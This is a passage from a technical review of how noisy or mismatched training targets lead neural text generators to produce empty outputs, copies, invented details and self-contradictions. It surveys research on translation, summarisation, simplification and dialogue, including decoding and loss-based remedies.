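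Alpaca provides the clearest link between a rare target and a common mode. A tag meaning "no output" appears in 28 of its 52,000 training examples (0.05%) and was the mode for 46 of the 1,000 instructions (4.6%). The evidence on LLaMA's repeated prompts is weaker because nobody counted how often passages repeat in its training data, and because a model trained to continue web text may reasonably continue a question by restating it.

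Whether a model's mode (its most probable output) was bad depended more on how many good answers the prompt allowed than on how long those answers were. When Alpaca was asked to recite the Declaration of Independence, its mode was the first 151 tokens of the preamble. When it was asked for a brief paragraph on the benefits of attending Arizona State University, its mode was an empty output.

The same pattern appears between tasks. Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (2022), in *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding*, trained the same type of network to translate and to correct grammar. Different people's corrections of a sentence are much more alike than their translations of one. Wide beams damaged the translations but not the corrections. For corrections, every beam wider than 10 found the mode, whereas for translations even a width of 500 missed it for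 more than 20% of sentences. The grammar model assigned its most probable output 40% of the probability on average, so a bad output would need more than that to displace it. The experiment did not vary the amount of noise, so it supports only the part of the argument about the number of good outputs.

### Model error

Bad modes may have causes other than noisy data. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey, defines a search error as a failure to find the highest-scoring output, and a model error as the model giving a worse translation a higher score. Stahlberg and Byrne attributed the empty modes to model error, with good reason. When they required outputs to be longer than a quarter of the source sentence, which ruled out empty ones, many of the resulting modes were still far too short. That looks more like a general bias towards short outputs than the effect of a few blank targets.

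Noise can't explain every case. Yoshida and colleagues trained the language model GPT-2 to write the last sentence of five-sentence stories. The model's most probable output was empty for 28.7% of 1,571 stories, although the stories were much cleaner than translation data. They accept that this is model error, probably left over from GPT-2's earlier training.

Model error probably contributes to copying too. Ott and colleagues used BLEU to measure how similar two translations of the same sentence are. Pairs of human translations into French scored 44.5 on average, but pairs sampled from the model scored only 28.6, so the model spread its probability over too wide a range of texts. Each good translation then gets less probability than it should, and a smaller share of copies in the training data is enough to make a copy more probable than any of them. If a model spreads its probability over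 twice as many translations as the data contain, the share of copies needed falls by about half.

Model error is therefore more an addition to the noise argument than an alternative to it. Current models have real defects that better models might reduce, but removing all of them would still leave the threshold of 1/(N + 1).

### The mode as a poor summary

Another objection is that the mode is a poor guide to what a model has learned. Yoshida's thesis gives the example of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. In 100 tosses the number of heads is almost always between 50 and 70, yet the most probable single sequence is 100 heads. The mode is very different from a typical result here, even though no noise or error is involved.

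Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, made this case for translation using six systems that translated between English and German, Nepali or Sinhala, drawing 1,000 samples per sentence. The samples largely reproduced the lengths and word patterns of human translations, while beam search usually produced shorter texts. For 37.0% of held-out English sentences, all 1,000 German samples differed from one another. On Nepali and Sinhala test material from unfamiliar subject areas, the beam search output was among the 1,000 samples for fewer than one sentence in ten.

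Empty translations were also rare. They appeared at least once for 7.2% to 29.1% of held-out sentences, depending on the system, and for those sentences only about once in the 1,000 samples. Judging these systems by their most probable outputs would therefore give the false impression that they had learned to output nothing.

This is a strong argument against judging a model by its mode, but the mode's tiny probability does not explain why it is so often bad, because any single good translation is just as improbable. For a Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand, Yoshida and colleagues found that the empty output had a probability of about 0.0004. The most probable 12-token output, with a probability of only 0.00007, was "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people."

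They also looked at ten randomly chosen longer sentences for which the most probable output was empty. For eight of them, the most probable 12-token output was grammatical, although 12 tokens were often too few for the full meaning. If high probability itself led to bad text, these outputs should have been bad too. Their quality suggests that a few specific bad texts are more probable than many good ones, which is what low-entropy noise would produce. The evidence is limited to short outputs because exact search at a fixed length takes too long beyond about 12 tokens.

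### Decoding by agreement

If the trouble comes from comparing texts one by one, a decoder can instead favour texts that resemble many others. Minimum Bayes risk decoding does this. It draws n samples s₁ … sₙ from the model, scores each one by its average similarity to all of them, and returns the one with the highest score:

score(sᵢ) = [u(sᵢ, s₁) + u(sᵢ, s₂) + … + u(sᵢ, sₙ)] / n

Here u is a measure of similarity between two texts, such as the proportion of words or character sequences they share.

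Suppose that 100 samples consist of ten identical copies and 90 different translations. Let the similarity be 1 between identical texts, 0.5 between any two different translations, and 0 between a copy and a translation. If each sample's score is its average similarity to all 100 samples, including itself, a copy scores (10 × 1)/100 = 0.10 and a translation scores (1 + 89 × 0.5)/100 = 0.455. A copy would score higher than a translation only if copies made up more than about a third of the samples.

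If u is instead 1 when two texts are identical and 0 otherwise, each copy still scores 0.10 but each translation scores only 0.01, so the copy is chosen. Eikema and Aziz observe that searching for the mode is the special case of minimum Bayes risk decoding in which only an exact match counts.

In *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*, Müller and Sennrich (2021) replaced between 0.1% and 50% of the training targets with copies of the source sentences. They then compared beam search of width 5 with minimum Bayes risk decoding over 100 samples. When about 10% of the training examples were copies, about 50% of the beam search outputs were copies, compared with under 10% for minimum Bayes risk decoding. For Arabic into German, minimum Bayes risk decoding scored more than 10 BLEU points higher than beam search when between 5% and 25% of the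 training examples were copies.

Both methods used the same trained models, so the extra copying must have come from beam search. Müller and Sennrich acknowledge that the setting is artificial, because developers can easily delete exact copies from their data.

Minimum Bayes risk decoding also has drawbacks. On ordinary data from familiar subject areas, it approached beam search in quality but did not beat it. It takes on the biases of its similarity measure. Translations came out too short with sentence-level BLEU and too long with measures that reward complete coverage. It is also computationally heavy, since 100 samples require about 10,000 comparisons per sentence.

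Yoshida and colleagues still search for a probable output but exclude known failures. At each step, a classifier estimates whether a partial output will become acceptable, and beam search adds that estimate to that output's score. On 248 prompts for LLaMA-7B, human raters preferred the resulting answers 55.0% of the time and those from ordinary beam search 30.5% of the time. But the developer has to know what counts as a failure and train a classifier to recognise it.

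### Sampling and scattered errors

Copy noise has little effect on random sampling. If a model gives the copy a probability of 1%, about one sample in 100 is a copy, no matter how many translations share the other 99%.

Copy noise can corrupt the mode while leaving most samples intact, but high-entropy noise, which consists of many different errors, corrupts samples and leaves the mode intact. Yoshida and colleagues imagine a collection of good 100-word stories in which each word has a one in ten chance of being misspelled. Samples from a perfect model of this collection would contain ten misspellings on average, and the chance of a sample with none would be 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003. (The paper prints 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which is the chance that every word is misspelled.) The mode would have no misspellings, because the correct spelling of each word is the most probable one.

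Most systems that sample use a low temperature, top-k sampling or nucleus sampling to reduce scattered errors, and these settings should also reduce copying. Suppose the first word of a copy has a probability of 0.01 and the best alternative has 0.5, a ratio of 1 to 50. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities before rescaling them, which makes the ratio 1 to 2,500. Low-temperature sampling approaches greedy decoding, which picks the most probable word at each step rather than the most probable whole output, so it tends to reject a copy at its first word.

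A few copies in the training data therefore cannot explain frequent copying by a system that samples. Either copies were common among the training examples that resemble the prompt, or the copying has another cause. However, a few copies can still lead to frequent copying if a system draws many samples and keeps the most probable one. Ott and colleagues did this with up to 10,000 samples per sentence, and the BLEU score of the chosen translation fell beyond a certain number of samples.

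Stock refusals in chat assistants, like copies, could be rare and still be the most probable output. Yoshida points out that a refusal with fixed wording might be the most probable response to an open-ended request even if the model gives refusing a probability of only 1%. Training on human ratings may make this less likely by narrowing the range of answers, which makes each good one more probable. In July 2023, 18 of 20 sonnets that Yoshida requested from GPT-4 began with the word "Upon".

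The argument explains copying but does not by itself explain self-contradiction. An input has only one exact copy, but a text can contradict itself in many ways, so contradictions are more like the scattered misspellings than the copies. Suppose a summariser has to guess a bridge's opening year twice, choosing independently each time from ten years of nearly equal probability. About 90% of its samples would give two different years, but its most probable output would give the likeliest year both times. Searching for the most probable output therefore removes the contradiction in this example, whereas with copy noise the same search produces the copy. Real models should contradict themselves much less often than this summariser, because their second guess depends on the first.

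## Targets that do not match their inputs, 2017 to 2026

A simple rule can find copied or empty targets because the error always takes the same form. Bad targets are harder to spot in datasets for summarising news, simplifying sentences and describing tables. Most are fluent, true sentences written for another purpose that a program later matched with an input. Some contain information that the input lacks, which makes a model more likely to invent details, and others barely differ from the input, which makes the model more likely to copy it.

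### Automatic pairing and its errors

WikiBio, a dataset from 2016, pairs the table of facts in a Wikipedia biography (the input) with the article's opening sentence (the target). *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation* (Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the drummer Michael Dahlquist. His table lists his occupation, his birth in Seattle in 1965 and his death in Skokie, Illinois, in 2005. The target repeats the dates and adds that he "was a drummer in the Seattle band Silkworm". This is correct, but Silkworm isn't in the table, so a system cannot infer the band's name from the input.

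Dhingra and colleagues had three people judge each pair of table and target, and by majority vote 62% of the targets contained information that the table did not support. The judges agreed only moderately, because it is unclear how much a reader may infer. For example, Filippova (2020) points out in *Controlled Hallucinations* that being born in Paris suggests French nationality but does not prove it.

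XSum, a collection of BBC articles, has a similar problem. *Training Dynamics for Text Summarization Models* (Goyal, Xu and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work that found unsupported content in around 70% of XSum's training data.

PWKP, the usual text simplification dataset of the early 2010s, contains about 108,000 sentence pairs. A program created them by matching sentences from ordinary Wikipedia with sentences from Simple English Wikipedia, an edition for children and people learning English. For *Problems in Current Text Simplification Research* (2015), Xu, Callison-Burch and Napoles read 200 of these pairs. In 17%, the two sentences differed in meaning or overlapped only partly. In another 33%, the meaning was the same but the "simple" sentence was no simpler. In one such pair, about a man's collapse on a hunting trip, the sentences differ only in the date format and the spelling of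 the name Strauss.

The remaining half were real simplifications, though some simplified only one word. Volunteers wrote Simple Wikipedia without specific guidelines and rarely by rewriting the ordinary article, so many sentences had no good match. Xu and colleagues proposed using Newsela instead, a collection of 1,130 news articles, each rewritten by professional editors at four reading levels. About half of the distinct words in Newsela's original articles are missing from the simplest versions, compared with a quarter in PWKP.

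### Extra content and invention

The target about Silkworm trains a model to invent details in the same way as the headline that added "Thursday". The model could memorise that this table goes with Silkworm, but that wouldn't help it describe any other drummer. If it instead learns that descriptions of drummers usually name a band, it has to make one up when the table doesn't give one.

Standard metrics can give such inventions high scores. Dhingra and colleagues compared three possible descriptions of Dahlquist using BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with the target. One that falsely placed him in the California band Grateful Dead scored 0.79, one that called him only a drummer scored 0.71, and one that correctly called him a drummer from Seattle scored 0.73. The false description scored highest because it had the same structure as the target. A developer who picks the model with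 the best BLEU score may therefore pick one that has learned to make up facts.

PARENT, the paper's own measure, accepts a word sequence if either the target or the table supports it. When checking for omissions, it gives little weight to parts of the target that the table does not support. It scored the three descriptions 0.76, 0.82 and 0.84. The paper also compared 13 versions of one network that differed only in their methods for searching for and choosing outputs. Across these versions, PARENT correlated with human preferences at 0.76. ROUGE, the usual overlap score for summaries, correlated at −0.59, so choosing by ROUGE would have tended to pick the worse versions.

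However, a model can be more reliable than its targets. The human judges, who were told to penalize unsupported information in a description, preferred the best network's output to the targets. The output averaged 0.40 and the targets 0.20 on a scale derived from the judges' choices.

### Near-identical pairs and copying

Simplification systems often return the input sentence unchanged or nearly so. Xu and colleagues cite one earlier system that left 22% of its test sentences unchanged. They also cite a translation-style system, trained on PWKP, that often did the same. Its developers blamed the many partly identical pairs in the data.

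In *Sentence Simplification with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang and Lapata (2017) found that 73% of target words in Newsela and 83% in the Wikipedia data also occurred in the source. An ordinary neural network trained on these pairs learned to copy too well and often made only trivial changes.

Some of this copying is legitimate, since an easy sentence needs no simplification. In a set of Newsela articles that annotators aligned by hand, the editors had copied 3,842 sentences and rephrased 8,216. But a network that has not learned to tell easy sentences from hard ones will also copy hard ones. A sentence also has many possible simplifications but only one copy. In one Wikipedia dataset that Xu and colleagues describe, 27% of the pairs were identical. If a model gives the copy a probability of 0.27 for every input, the copy is the most probable output unless a single simplification has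 more than 37% (0.27/0.73) of the remaining probability.

The matching programs made this worse. Jiang, Maddela and colleagues (2020) point out in *Neural CRF Model for Sentence Alignment in Text Simplification* that many of these programs paired the sentences that shared the most words, so they favoured near-copies and missed real paraphrases. The researchers trained an aligner on hand-matched articles to match sentences by their meaning and order. They also discarded pairs with very high or very low word overlap from their new Wikipedia dataset.

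They then trained the same network on the old Newsela pairs and on their new ones. In a check of 100 outputs from each, the network trained on the new pairs paraphrased and deleted 25% more. Its average human rating rose from 2.70 to 3.39 out of 5. But the new training set was four times as large, so better matching may explain only part of the gain. An older type of network, rated the same way, fell from 3.31 to 3.22.

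Other researchers changed the training method instead of the data. Zhang and Lapata first trained a network normally, then rewarded it for outputs that were simple, fluent and close in meaning to the source. In *Complexity-Weighted Loss and Diverse Reranking for Sentence Simplification*, Kriz, Sedoc and colleagues (2019) gave simple words more weight in the loss. They also tried generating many candidates, grouping similar ones and choosing among the groups by fluency and closeness of meaning. They evaluated their results mainly with SARI, which scores how correctly words are added, kept and deleted.

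| System | SARI on Newsela |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 36.3 |
| Zhang and Lapata's rewards | 36.0 |
| Kriz and colleagues' weighted loss | 36.0 |
| Choice among grouped candidates | 37.2 |

Only choosing among candidates improved on the ordinary network, and the gain was small. SARI gives partial credit for copying. In Jiang and colleagues' Wikipedia test, the unchanged input scored 25.9 and the best system scored 36.6. The unchanged input scored higher than every system on the part of SARI that measures which words to keep.

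Near-copies were still a problem in 2026. In *Align and Shine*, Hilasaca, Khallaf and Sharoff (2026) matched Wikipedia articles with articles from Vikidia, an encyclopedia for children, in five languages. They discarded every pair with a similarity above 0.95, reasoning that a simplifier learns nothing from a near-copy. Removing mismatched pairs was harder. In English, only 56% of their best method's matches agreed exactly with a human annotator's, or 63% counting partial agreement.

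### Which noise produces which error

Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, tested whether the pattern of mismatches in the training data affects the kind of error a model makes. They started with 160,000 German–English pairs from transcribed talks and added 21,000 pairs of unrelated sentences, about 12% of the total. In one version of the added pairs, no input or target appeared twice. In the others, 21 inputs, 21 targets or 21 complete pairs each appeared 1,000 times.

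They then translated 21 sentences with each model and read the results. These sentences were the repeated inputs in two of the versions and were new to the other models.

| Noise added | German into English | English into German |
|---|---|---|
| None | No hallucinations | No hallucinations |
| All inputs and targets different | 7 hallucinations | 3 hallucinations |
| Repeated targets, different inputs | 9 hallucinations, 8 of them exact training targets | 2 hallucinations, both exact training targets |
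| Repeated inputs, different targets | 16 looping outputs | 10 looping outputs |
| Repeated pairs | All 21 wrong targets reproduced | All 21 wrong targets reproduced |

Given a German sentence about an unpleasant situation to be avoided in future, the model trained with repeated targets produced a sentence about a football player's victory. That output was one of the repeated targets, which the model had learned to produce for unrelated inputs. The model trained with repeated inputs produced a rambling sentence about the US in which "has been in the past" occurred twice. Its training data paired that German input with 1,000 unrelated targets, so the input did not indicate which output to produce.

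With 21 test sentences, the exact counts mean little, and the smaller effect for English into German may be chance. But the contrast between memorised and looping outputs appears in both translation directions, and the models differed only in the noise. The looping result is narrower than the memorisation result because Raunak and colleagues tested for loops on the same inputs that had appeared with 1,000 targets each. Their test doesn't show that such noise causes loops on other sentences.

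An ordinary quality test would not have detected any of this. On held-out talks, the German–English models trained with added noise scored between 33.3 and 34.0 BLEU, compared with 33.7 without it. The added inputs came from a different collection of texts, so the models could translate talks correctly and still make errors on sentences that resembled the noise.

These errors can also spread between models, because developers often train one model on another's translations. Raunak and colleagues carried out the translation step on the original German inputs and counted likely hallucinations automatically. They found 41 in the human translations, 120 in translations from the model trained without added noise, and 688 in translations from the model trained with repeated targets. Their counting method relies on repeated outputs, among other signs, and missed most of the loops.

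### Copying comes first, invention later

Goyal and colleagues studied when, during training, a summariser learns to copy its input and when it learns to make factual errors. They fine-tuned two pretrained networks, BART and PEGASUS, by training them further on summarisation examples. They used XSum and two datasets whose targets stay closer to the source, CNN/DailyMail (news) and MediaSum (interviews). At ten points during training, they had each model summarise 800 articles and measured the overlap rate between summary and source for sequences of one to four words. They used an automatic classifier to estimate how many of the generated sentences contained factual errors.

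All the models copied heavily at first and then copied less. On XSum, BART's overlap rate fell to that of the targets after 10% of training, and PEGASUS's after about 30%. On the other two datasets, the models' overlap rates stayed above those of the targets throughout training. On CNN/DailyMail, they levelled off well above the targets' rate, after 30% of training for BART and 60% for PEGASUS.

To find out why, Goyal and colleagues took 1,000 training examples from each dataset and compared the quarter whose targets overlapped most with their sources to the quarter whose targets overlapped least. On CNN/DailyMail and MediaSum, BART gave much higher probabilities to the high-overlap targets. Its probabilities for the low-overlap targets rose steadily during training, so it was learning to paraphrase. But decoding favours the most probable continuation, which was usually still the copied one.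 As with copied translations, the output therefore showed only part of what the model had learned.

Goyal and colleagues describe copying as a skill that the models learn early, but they also suggest that the overlap at the start came from the pretrained networks. If so, the models may have inherited copying, and fine-tuning mainly taught them how much less to copy.

Factual errors became more frequent with training, although Goyal and colleagues had expected them to become rarer. On CNN/DailyMail and MediaSum, the error rate rose as the models copied less. When BART's overlap with its input dropped suddenly on CNN/DailyMail, its errors increased too. Rewording may simply create more chances for mistakes. The XSum result is more telling because errors still increased gradually there, even though overlap had levelled off early.

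One XSum article concerned a suspect package at a politician's office. During training, BART soon gave a high probability to "package", a word in the target that the article supports. "Party", which the article doesn't support, became probable only later. Unsupported words generally had lower probabilities than supported ones throughout training. This makes sense because a model can learn from almost every example to reuse the input, but nothing in an example's input implies its unsupported details.

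Stopping training early is not a complete solution, because BART's ROUGE score on XSum rose from 41.9 to 44.7 after its overlap had levelled off. But ROUGE measures similarity to the same noisy targets, so part of that gain may come from imitating their unsupported content.

### Leaving out part of the loss

A high loss can help identify unsupported content when that content is hard to predict. In Kang and Hashimoto's sample of 300 Gigaword headlines, those that required new facts had an average loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for the rest. More than 80% of the headlines with a loss above 40 required new facts.

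Their method, loss truncation, has three steps:

1. Train on all the data for a while, because losses are uninformative at the start.
2. Estimate from the last 10,000 examples which loss separates the worst-fitting fraction c from the rest.
3. Continue training, but skip every example whose loss is above that threshold.

The first step also lets the model learn grammar and style from examples that it will later skip.

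Kang and Hashimoto support the method with a mathematical guarantee. Suppose a judge sees texts of which half come from people and half from the model, and has to tell them apart. If the best possible judge is wrong with probability e, the distance between the two sources is 1 − 2e. It is 0 if the judge can only guess and 1 if the judge is always right. Now suppose that 10% of the targets are bad, and that a model reproduces the good 90% perfectly but never produces a bad one. The distance is only 0.1, although the model's log loss is infinite. If training leaves out a fraction c of the data, then

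distance² ≤ KL/2 + 2c + c²

where KL measures how far the model is from the data that remain. In the example KL is 0 and c is 0.1, so the distance can be at most √0.21, or 0.46. The actual value is 0.1, so the guarantee is loose, but ordinary log loss gives no useful limit at all in this case.

Human raters judged the method's headlines more factually accurate than those of the standard methods and about as accurate as human-written ones. The best results also depended on changing the decoding step to generate several headlines and choose at random among the more probable ones.

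Loss truncation, which skips the examples with the highest losses, is much less suited to copy noise. The 20-word copy in the earlier calculation has a loss of 5.0, while the correct translation, with an average probability of 0.7 per word, has a loss of 7.1. Once a model has learned to copy, loss truncation would therefore discard this good translation before the copy.

Goyal and colleagues applied the same idea to single tokens, and in both directions.

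To reduce invented content in XSum summaries, Goyal and colleagues trained BART normally for 5,000 steps, then for another 5,000 ignored every token whose loss was above the median of recent tokens. The error rate fell below that of ordinary training, while ROUGE and the overlap rate stayed about the same. Dropping whole summaries instead, as Kang and Hashimoto did, did not help here. Goyal and colleagues suggest that a 20-word summary may contain only three or four wrong words, which barely affect its average loss.

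One target said that the rugby player Jack Lam had signed a new two-year contract until 2018. The article did not give his first name or the year 2018, and the method ignored both during training. It also ignored "two" but kept "year", because it is easy to predict after "two". The method thus removes the start of an unsupported phrase more reliably than the rest.

One experiment tried to reduce copying on CNN/DailyMail and MediaSum by changing the loss partway through training. The model trained normally for 3,000 steps. For the next 5,000, the loss ignored the low-loss tokens, which the model already predicted best, with the threshold at the 20th percentile. The overlap rate dropped sharply as soon as these tokens were ignored, and came close to that of the targets. Starting from a BART model that had already learned to paraphrase on XSum did not work, because the model went back to copying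 after a few steps of ordinary training.

Given an article about a ferry accident, ordinary BART generated "The ship capsized Friday night as it sailed in bad weather conditions", which it copied almost word for word. The changed model's output began with "At least 21 dead after ferry capsizes near Sittwe", but its last sentence was still almost identical to one in the article, with "disasters" changed to "accidents".

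The two changes conflict, because a good paraphrase also has a high loss. One target described a goalkeeper as "partially successful" against a ban, where the article said that he had partially won his appeal. The second change is meant to encourage this kind of rewording, but the first would probably drop it. A developer whose data contain both problems has to decide which matters more. Reducing copying may also lead to more errors, because copying and errors were closely linked in ordinary training.

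### Telling the model how noisy each example is

Filippova kept every WikiBio training pair, gave each a noise score between 0 and 1, divided the scores into five levels, and added a tag for the level to the input. During training, the model can learn to associate unsupported content with the high-noise tags. When generating text after training, it always receives the tag for the lowest noise level.

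Filippova tried two ways of scoring noise. The first is the share of distinct words in the target that do not occur in the table. Dahlquist's target has 16 distinct words, counting dates but not punctuation. Six are missing from his table, "was", "a", "in", "the", "band" and "Silkworm", so the score is 6/16, or 0.375. Only "band" and "Silkworm" relate to the unsupported claim. A target that rephrases the table without adding anything can also get a high score.

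The second score compares two models, one that takes the table as input and one trained only on the targets. If the table supports the next word, the first model should predict that word better. Suppose a target calls someone a French writer, and the table gives the profession but not the nationality. After "is a", the first model predicts "writer", while the second gives a little probability to many continuations, including "French". The score is the share of words that the first model predicts wrongly and the second model gives a higher probability than the first does.

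People rated 200 outputs from each system, with three ratings per output:

| System | Faithful | Faithful or mostly faithful | Table cells covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 51% | 67% | 4.5 |
| Tags from word overlap | 76% | 82% | 4.3 |
| Tags from two models | 66% | 80% | 4.5 |
| Earlier model redesigned to reduce hallucination | 68% | 92% | 4.1 |

A system can easily become more faithful by including less information, as the redesigned model did to some extent. With the tags based on two models, outputs still covered as many table cells as before. Which system is best depends on whether "mostly faithful" is good enough, a label raters often chose for reasonable inferences.

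Filippova also trained a model on only the cleanest 20% of the data, as measured by word overlap. Compared with ordinary training, this barely raised precision on PARENT, from 75.9 to 76.3, and lowered recall from 42.0 to 37.7. The model with tags from word overlap reached a precision of 79.5, so the noisy examples were apparently still useful when tags distinguished them from the clean ones.

### Whether clean data would be enough

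The experiments with added noise show that bad targets can cause invention, but not that they cause all of it. The result for the model trained on the cleanest 20% of WikiBio suggests that some invention has other causes, although that model had much less data and word overlap is a crude test of how clean the targets are.

Maynez and colleagues compared several summarisers trained on XSum, and human judges rated the one that started from a pretrained network as the most faithful. All the summarisers had the same noisy targets, so the difference must come from that model's pretraining or its design.

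Raunak and colleagues also produced hallucinations without adding any noise. They trained ten translation models on different random parts of the data. For each training pair, they compared the models that had seen it with those that had not. If only the models that had seen the pair translated the sentence well, they had probably memorised it. Raunak and colleagues then took the 100 most memorised sentences and 100 random ones, and tried putting common words in front of each, one at a time. At least one such word turned an acceptable translation into an unrelated one for 51 of the memorised sentences, but for only one of the random ones.

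Many of the memorised pairs were unusual but not wrong, such as sums or the same word several times in a row. A correct example can therefore lead to hallucination if it is too rare for the model to generalise from it. The difference shrank to eight sentences against four when the researchers measured memorisation by counting only exact matches with the target.

The most direct test is to correct the targets by hand. For *ToTTo* (2020), Parikh, Wang and colleagues had annotators revise Wikipedia sentences so that a table supported them. Models trained on these pairs produced fluent text but still often added phrases that the table did not support. Clean targets remove one cause of unsupported text, but a network can still continue a sentence with whatever usually comes next.

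Work on large language models has shifted the question from whether a target is correct to whether the model has any basis for it. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model to answer factual questions without looking anything up, using some answers it could already give and others that were new to it. The model learned the new facts more slowly, and the more of them it learned, the more often it answered other questions wrongly. Stopping the training early reduced the damage. Goyal and colleagues similarly found that models trained on XSum learned unsupported details late, but the targets in the 2024 study were true.

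Training targets for unfamiliar questions strongly affect how a model answers other unfamiliar questions. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, changed the targets for questions that a model could not answer. The model learned to answer other unfamiliar questions confidently when those targets were confident answers, and to admit ignorance when they were admissions of ignorance. This supports the view that the data matter, but it also means that the right target depends on the model as well as on the facts.

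Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models would generate false statements even if their training text had no errors. Generating only true statements is at least as hard as telling true statements from plausible false ones, because a model that could do the first could also be used for the second. Their main example is birthdays, which follow no pattern, so a model has to see each one often enough to learn it. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect a model trained to match that text to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

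The argument applies to models that always answer. A model can avoid the errors by answering "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues point out that most tests give no credit for this and so reward guessing. The argument is also strongest for facts that a model has to recall. A summariser is given the article and could leave out details that the article doesn't support, so noisy targets remain a more plausible cause of invented details in summaries than in answers from memory.

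## Contradictions in dialogue systems, 2018 to 2022

Chatbots have to supply details that their input does not contain. A chatbot asked its age, for example, has to make up an answer and then give the same one if asked again. *I like fish, especially dolphins* (Nie, Williamson and colleagues, 2020) gives a typical failure. A person asked a chatbot what it did for a living, and it said it was a stay-at-home mom. When the person asked how many kids it had, it replied that it had none yet but planned to get married soon.

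A chatbot's turns in one conversation together make up one output, so a conflict between two of them is a self-contradiction. Each reply may be fine on its own, so a measure that scores replies one at a time misses the conflict. Translations and summaries can be checked against a source, but the only evidence of this error is what the chatbot said earlier. This is probably why researchers first studied self-contradiction closely in chatbots. The earlier turns are also part of the input for each new reply, so the model can use them to stay consistent.

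### One model trained on many speakers

Li, Galley and colleagues (2016), in *A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model*, trained a network on about 25 million snippets of Twitter conversation. When they asked in three different ways where it lived, it answered Los Angeles, Madrid and England. It gave its age as 16 and then as 18. They list these as separate exchanges, so some of the conflicting answers may come from different conversations rather than the same one.

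*Neural Approaches to Conversational AI*, a 2018 survey, attributes contradictions to the training data. It points out that "23", "27" and "40" are all valid replies to "how old are you?" and that all of them occur in the data, because different people are speaking. It describes such examples as "akin to noise to any learning algorithm". Each answer may have been true for the person who gave it, and it acts as noise only because the input doesn't identify the speaker, just as Dahlquist's table did not mention his band.

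That explanation seems incomplete, because telling the model who is speaking reduced the inconsistency only modestly. Li, Galley and colleagues learned a separate vector (a list of numbers) for each of 74,003 Twitter users and gave it to the network along with the message. They then asked 24 pairs of related questions, such as which country and which city the speaker lived in. Leaving out ties, judges found the new model more consistent in 56.7% of cases, though usually only somewhat. The new model was clearly more consistent in 6.1% of cases, and the ordinary model in 1.6%. One simulated user still gave its major as business and then as psychology.

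The gain is small, but this was not a strong test. The data had only about 92 conversational turns per user, and most users probably never mentioned their major.

### Dialogue NLI

*Dialogue Natural Language Inference* (Welleck, Weston and colleagues, 2018) uses an entailment model to check consistency. Its training pairs come from Persona-Chat, a set of conversations in which each participant plays a character described in a few sentences.

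Annotators first reduced each of the 10,832 character sentences to a triple. "I have a pet dog", for example, became (I, have_pet, dog). A program then linked lines of conversation to these triples by matching words, and used the triples to label pairs:

- Two sentences with the same triple entail each other.
- Small talk, or two unrelated facts such as owning a car and owning a pet, is neutral.
- A contradiction results from changing the relation (liking and disliking cooking), the thing described (being short and being tall) or a number (three sisters and four sisters).

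The resulting training set has 310,110 sentence pairs, split almost evenly among the three labels. The definition of contradiction was deliberately broad and covered any two sentences that the same person would be unlikely to say both of. "I'm a lawyer" and "I'm a doctor" count, although both could be true of one person.

The automatic labels were noisy. Three people checked each of the 16,500 test pairs, and at least two agreed with the program's label on only 75% of the pairs. Agreement was 88% for contradictions made by changing a number, but 67% for those made by changing the thing described.

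A classifier trained on the dataset labelled 92% of the confirmed pairs correctly. A similar classifier trained on image captions labelled 47% correctly, so ordinary entailment data transferred poorly to conversation.

Welleck and colleagues used their classifier to re-rank the replies of a chatbot that chose from a list of human-written sentences. Each candidate's new score was

new score = s − λ(s₁ − sₖ)c

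where s is the chatbot's own score for the candidate, and s₁ and sₖ are the highest and the k-th highest scores in the list. The classifier supplies c, its highest confidence that the candidate contradicts any sentence describing the character, or 0 if it finds no contradiction. With λ = 1 and k = 10, the values in the experiment, a top candidate that certainly contradicts the character falls to the level of the tenth. In one example the character loved country music, but the chatbot's two favourite replies were that it didn't like country and that it hated it. The classifier flagged both with near-certainty.

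Re-ranking lowered the share of contradictory first choices from 32.5% to 9.0% in a test about possessions, from 17.6% to 4.1% for likes, and from 8.0% to 5.7% for attributes. These tests favoured the method because the same triples defined contradictions in the tests and in the classifier's training data. In 100 live conversations with each version of the chatbot, people marked about 25% of replies as contradictory without re-ranking and 16% with it. The margins of uncertainty, eight and six points, are about as large as the difference.

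The method also compared replies only with the character description, not with the chatbot's earlier replies. It mainly prevented conflicts with the input and would not have caught a chatbot that invented a sister and later denied having one.

### Unlikelihood training

Re-ranking leaves the chatbot unchanged. *Generating Persona Consistent Dialogues by Exploiting Natural Language Inference* (2019) noted that nobody had yet used such consistency detection in models that generate their own replies. Li, Roller and colleagues built the contradiction labels into training in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training* (2019).

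Ordinary training raises the probability of good targets, and a contradictory reply becomes less probable only as a side effect. Unlikelihood training also lowers the probability of bad replies directly. For a contradictory reply z₁ … zₙ to an input x, the extra loss is

unlikelihood loss = −log(1 − p(z₁ | x)) − … − log(1 − p(zₙ | x, z₁ … zₙ₋₁))

and the total is

total loss = ordinary loss on good replies + α × unlikelihood loss on contradictory ones

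where α sets the strength of the penalty. A token of the bad reply with probability 0.9 adds 2.30 to the unlikelihood loss, while one with probability 0.01 adds only 0.01. The penalty falls on every token of the bad reply, including harmless ones.

The researchers started with a network trained on about 2.2 billion examples from Reddit. They used Dialogue NLI's entailing and neutral pairs as good examples and about 110,000 contradictory pairs as bad ones. They tested the result by measuring perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A higher perplexity means a less probable reply. For example, at a perplexity of 12.5, the typical probability of a token is 1/12.5, or 0.08.

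| Second sentence | Perplexity, ordinary training | Perplexity, unlikelihood training |
|---|---|---|
| Entailed, from the same conversation | 8.5 | 9.1 |
| Entailed, matched by triple only | 17.5 | 26.6 |
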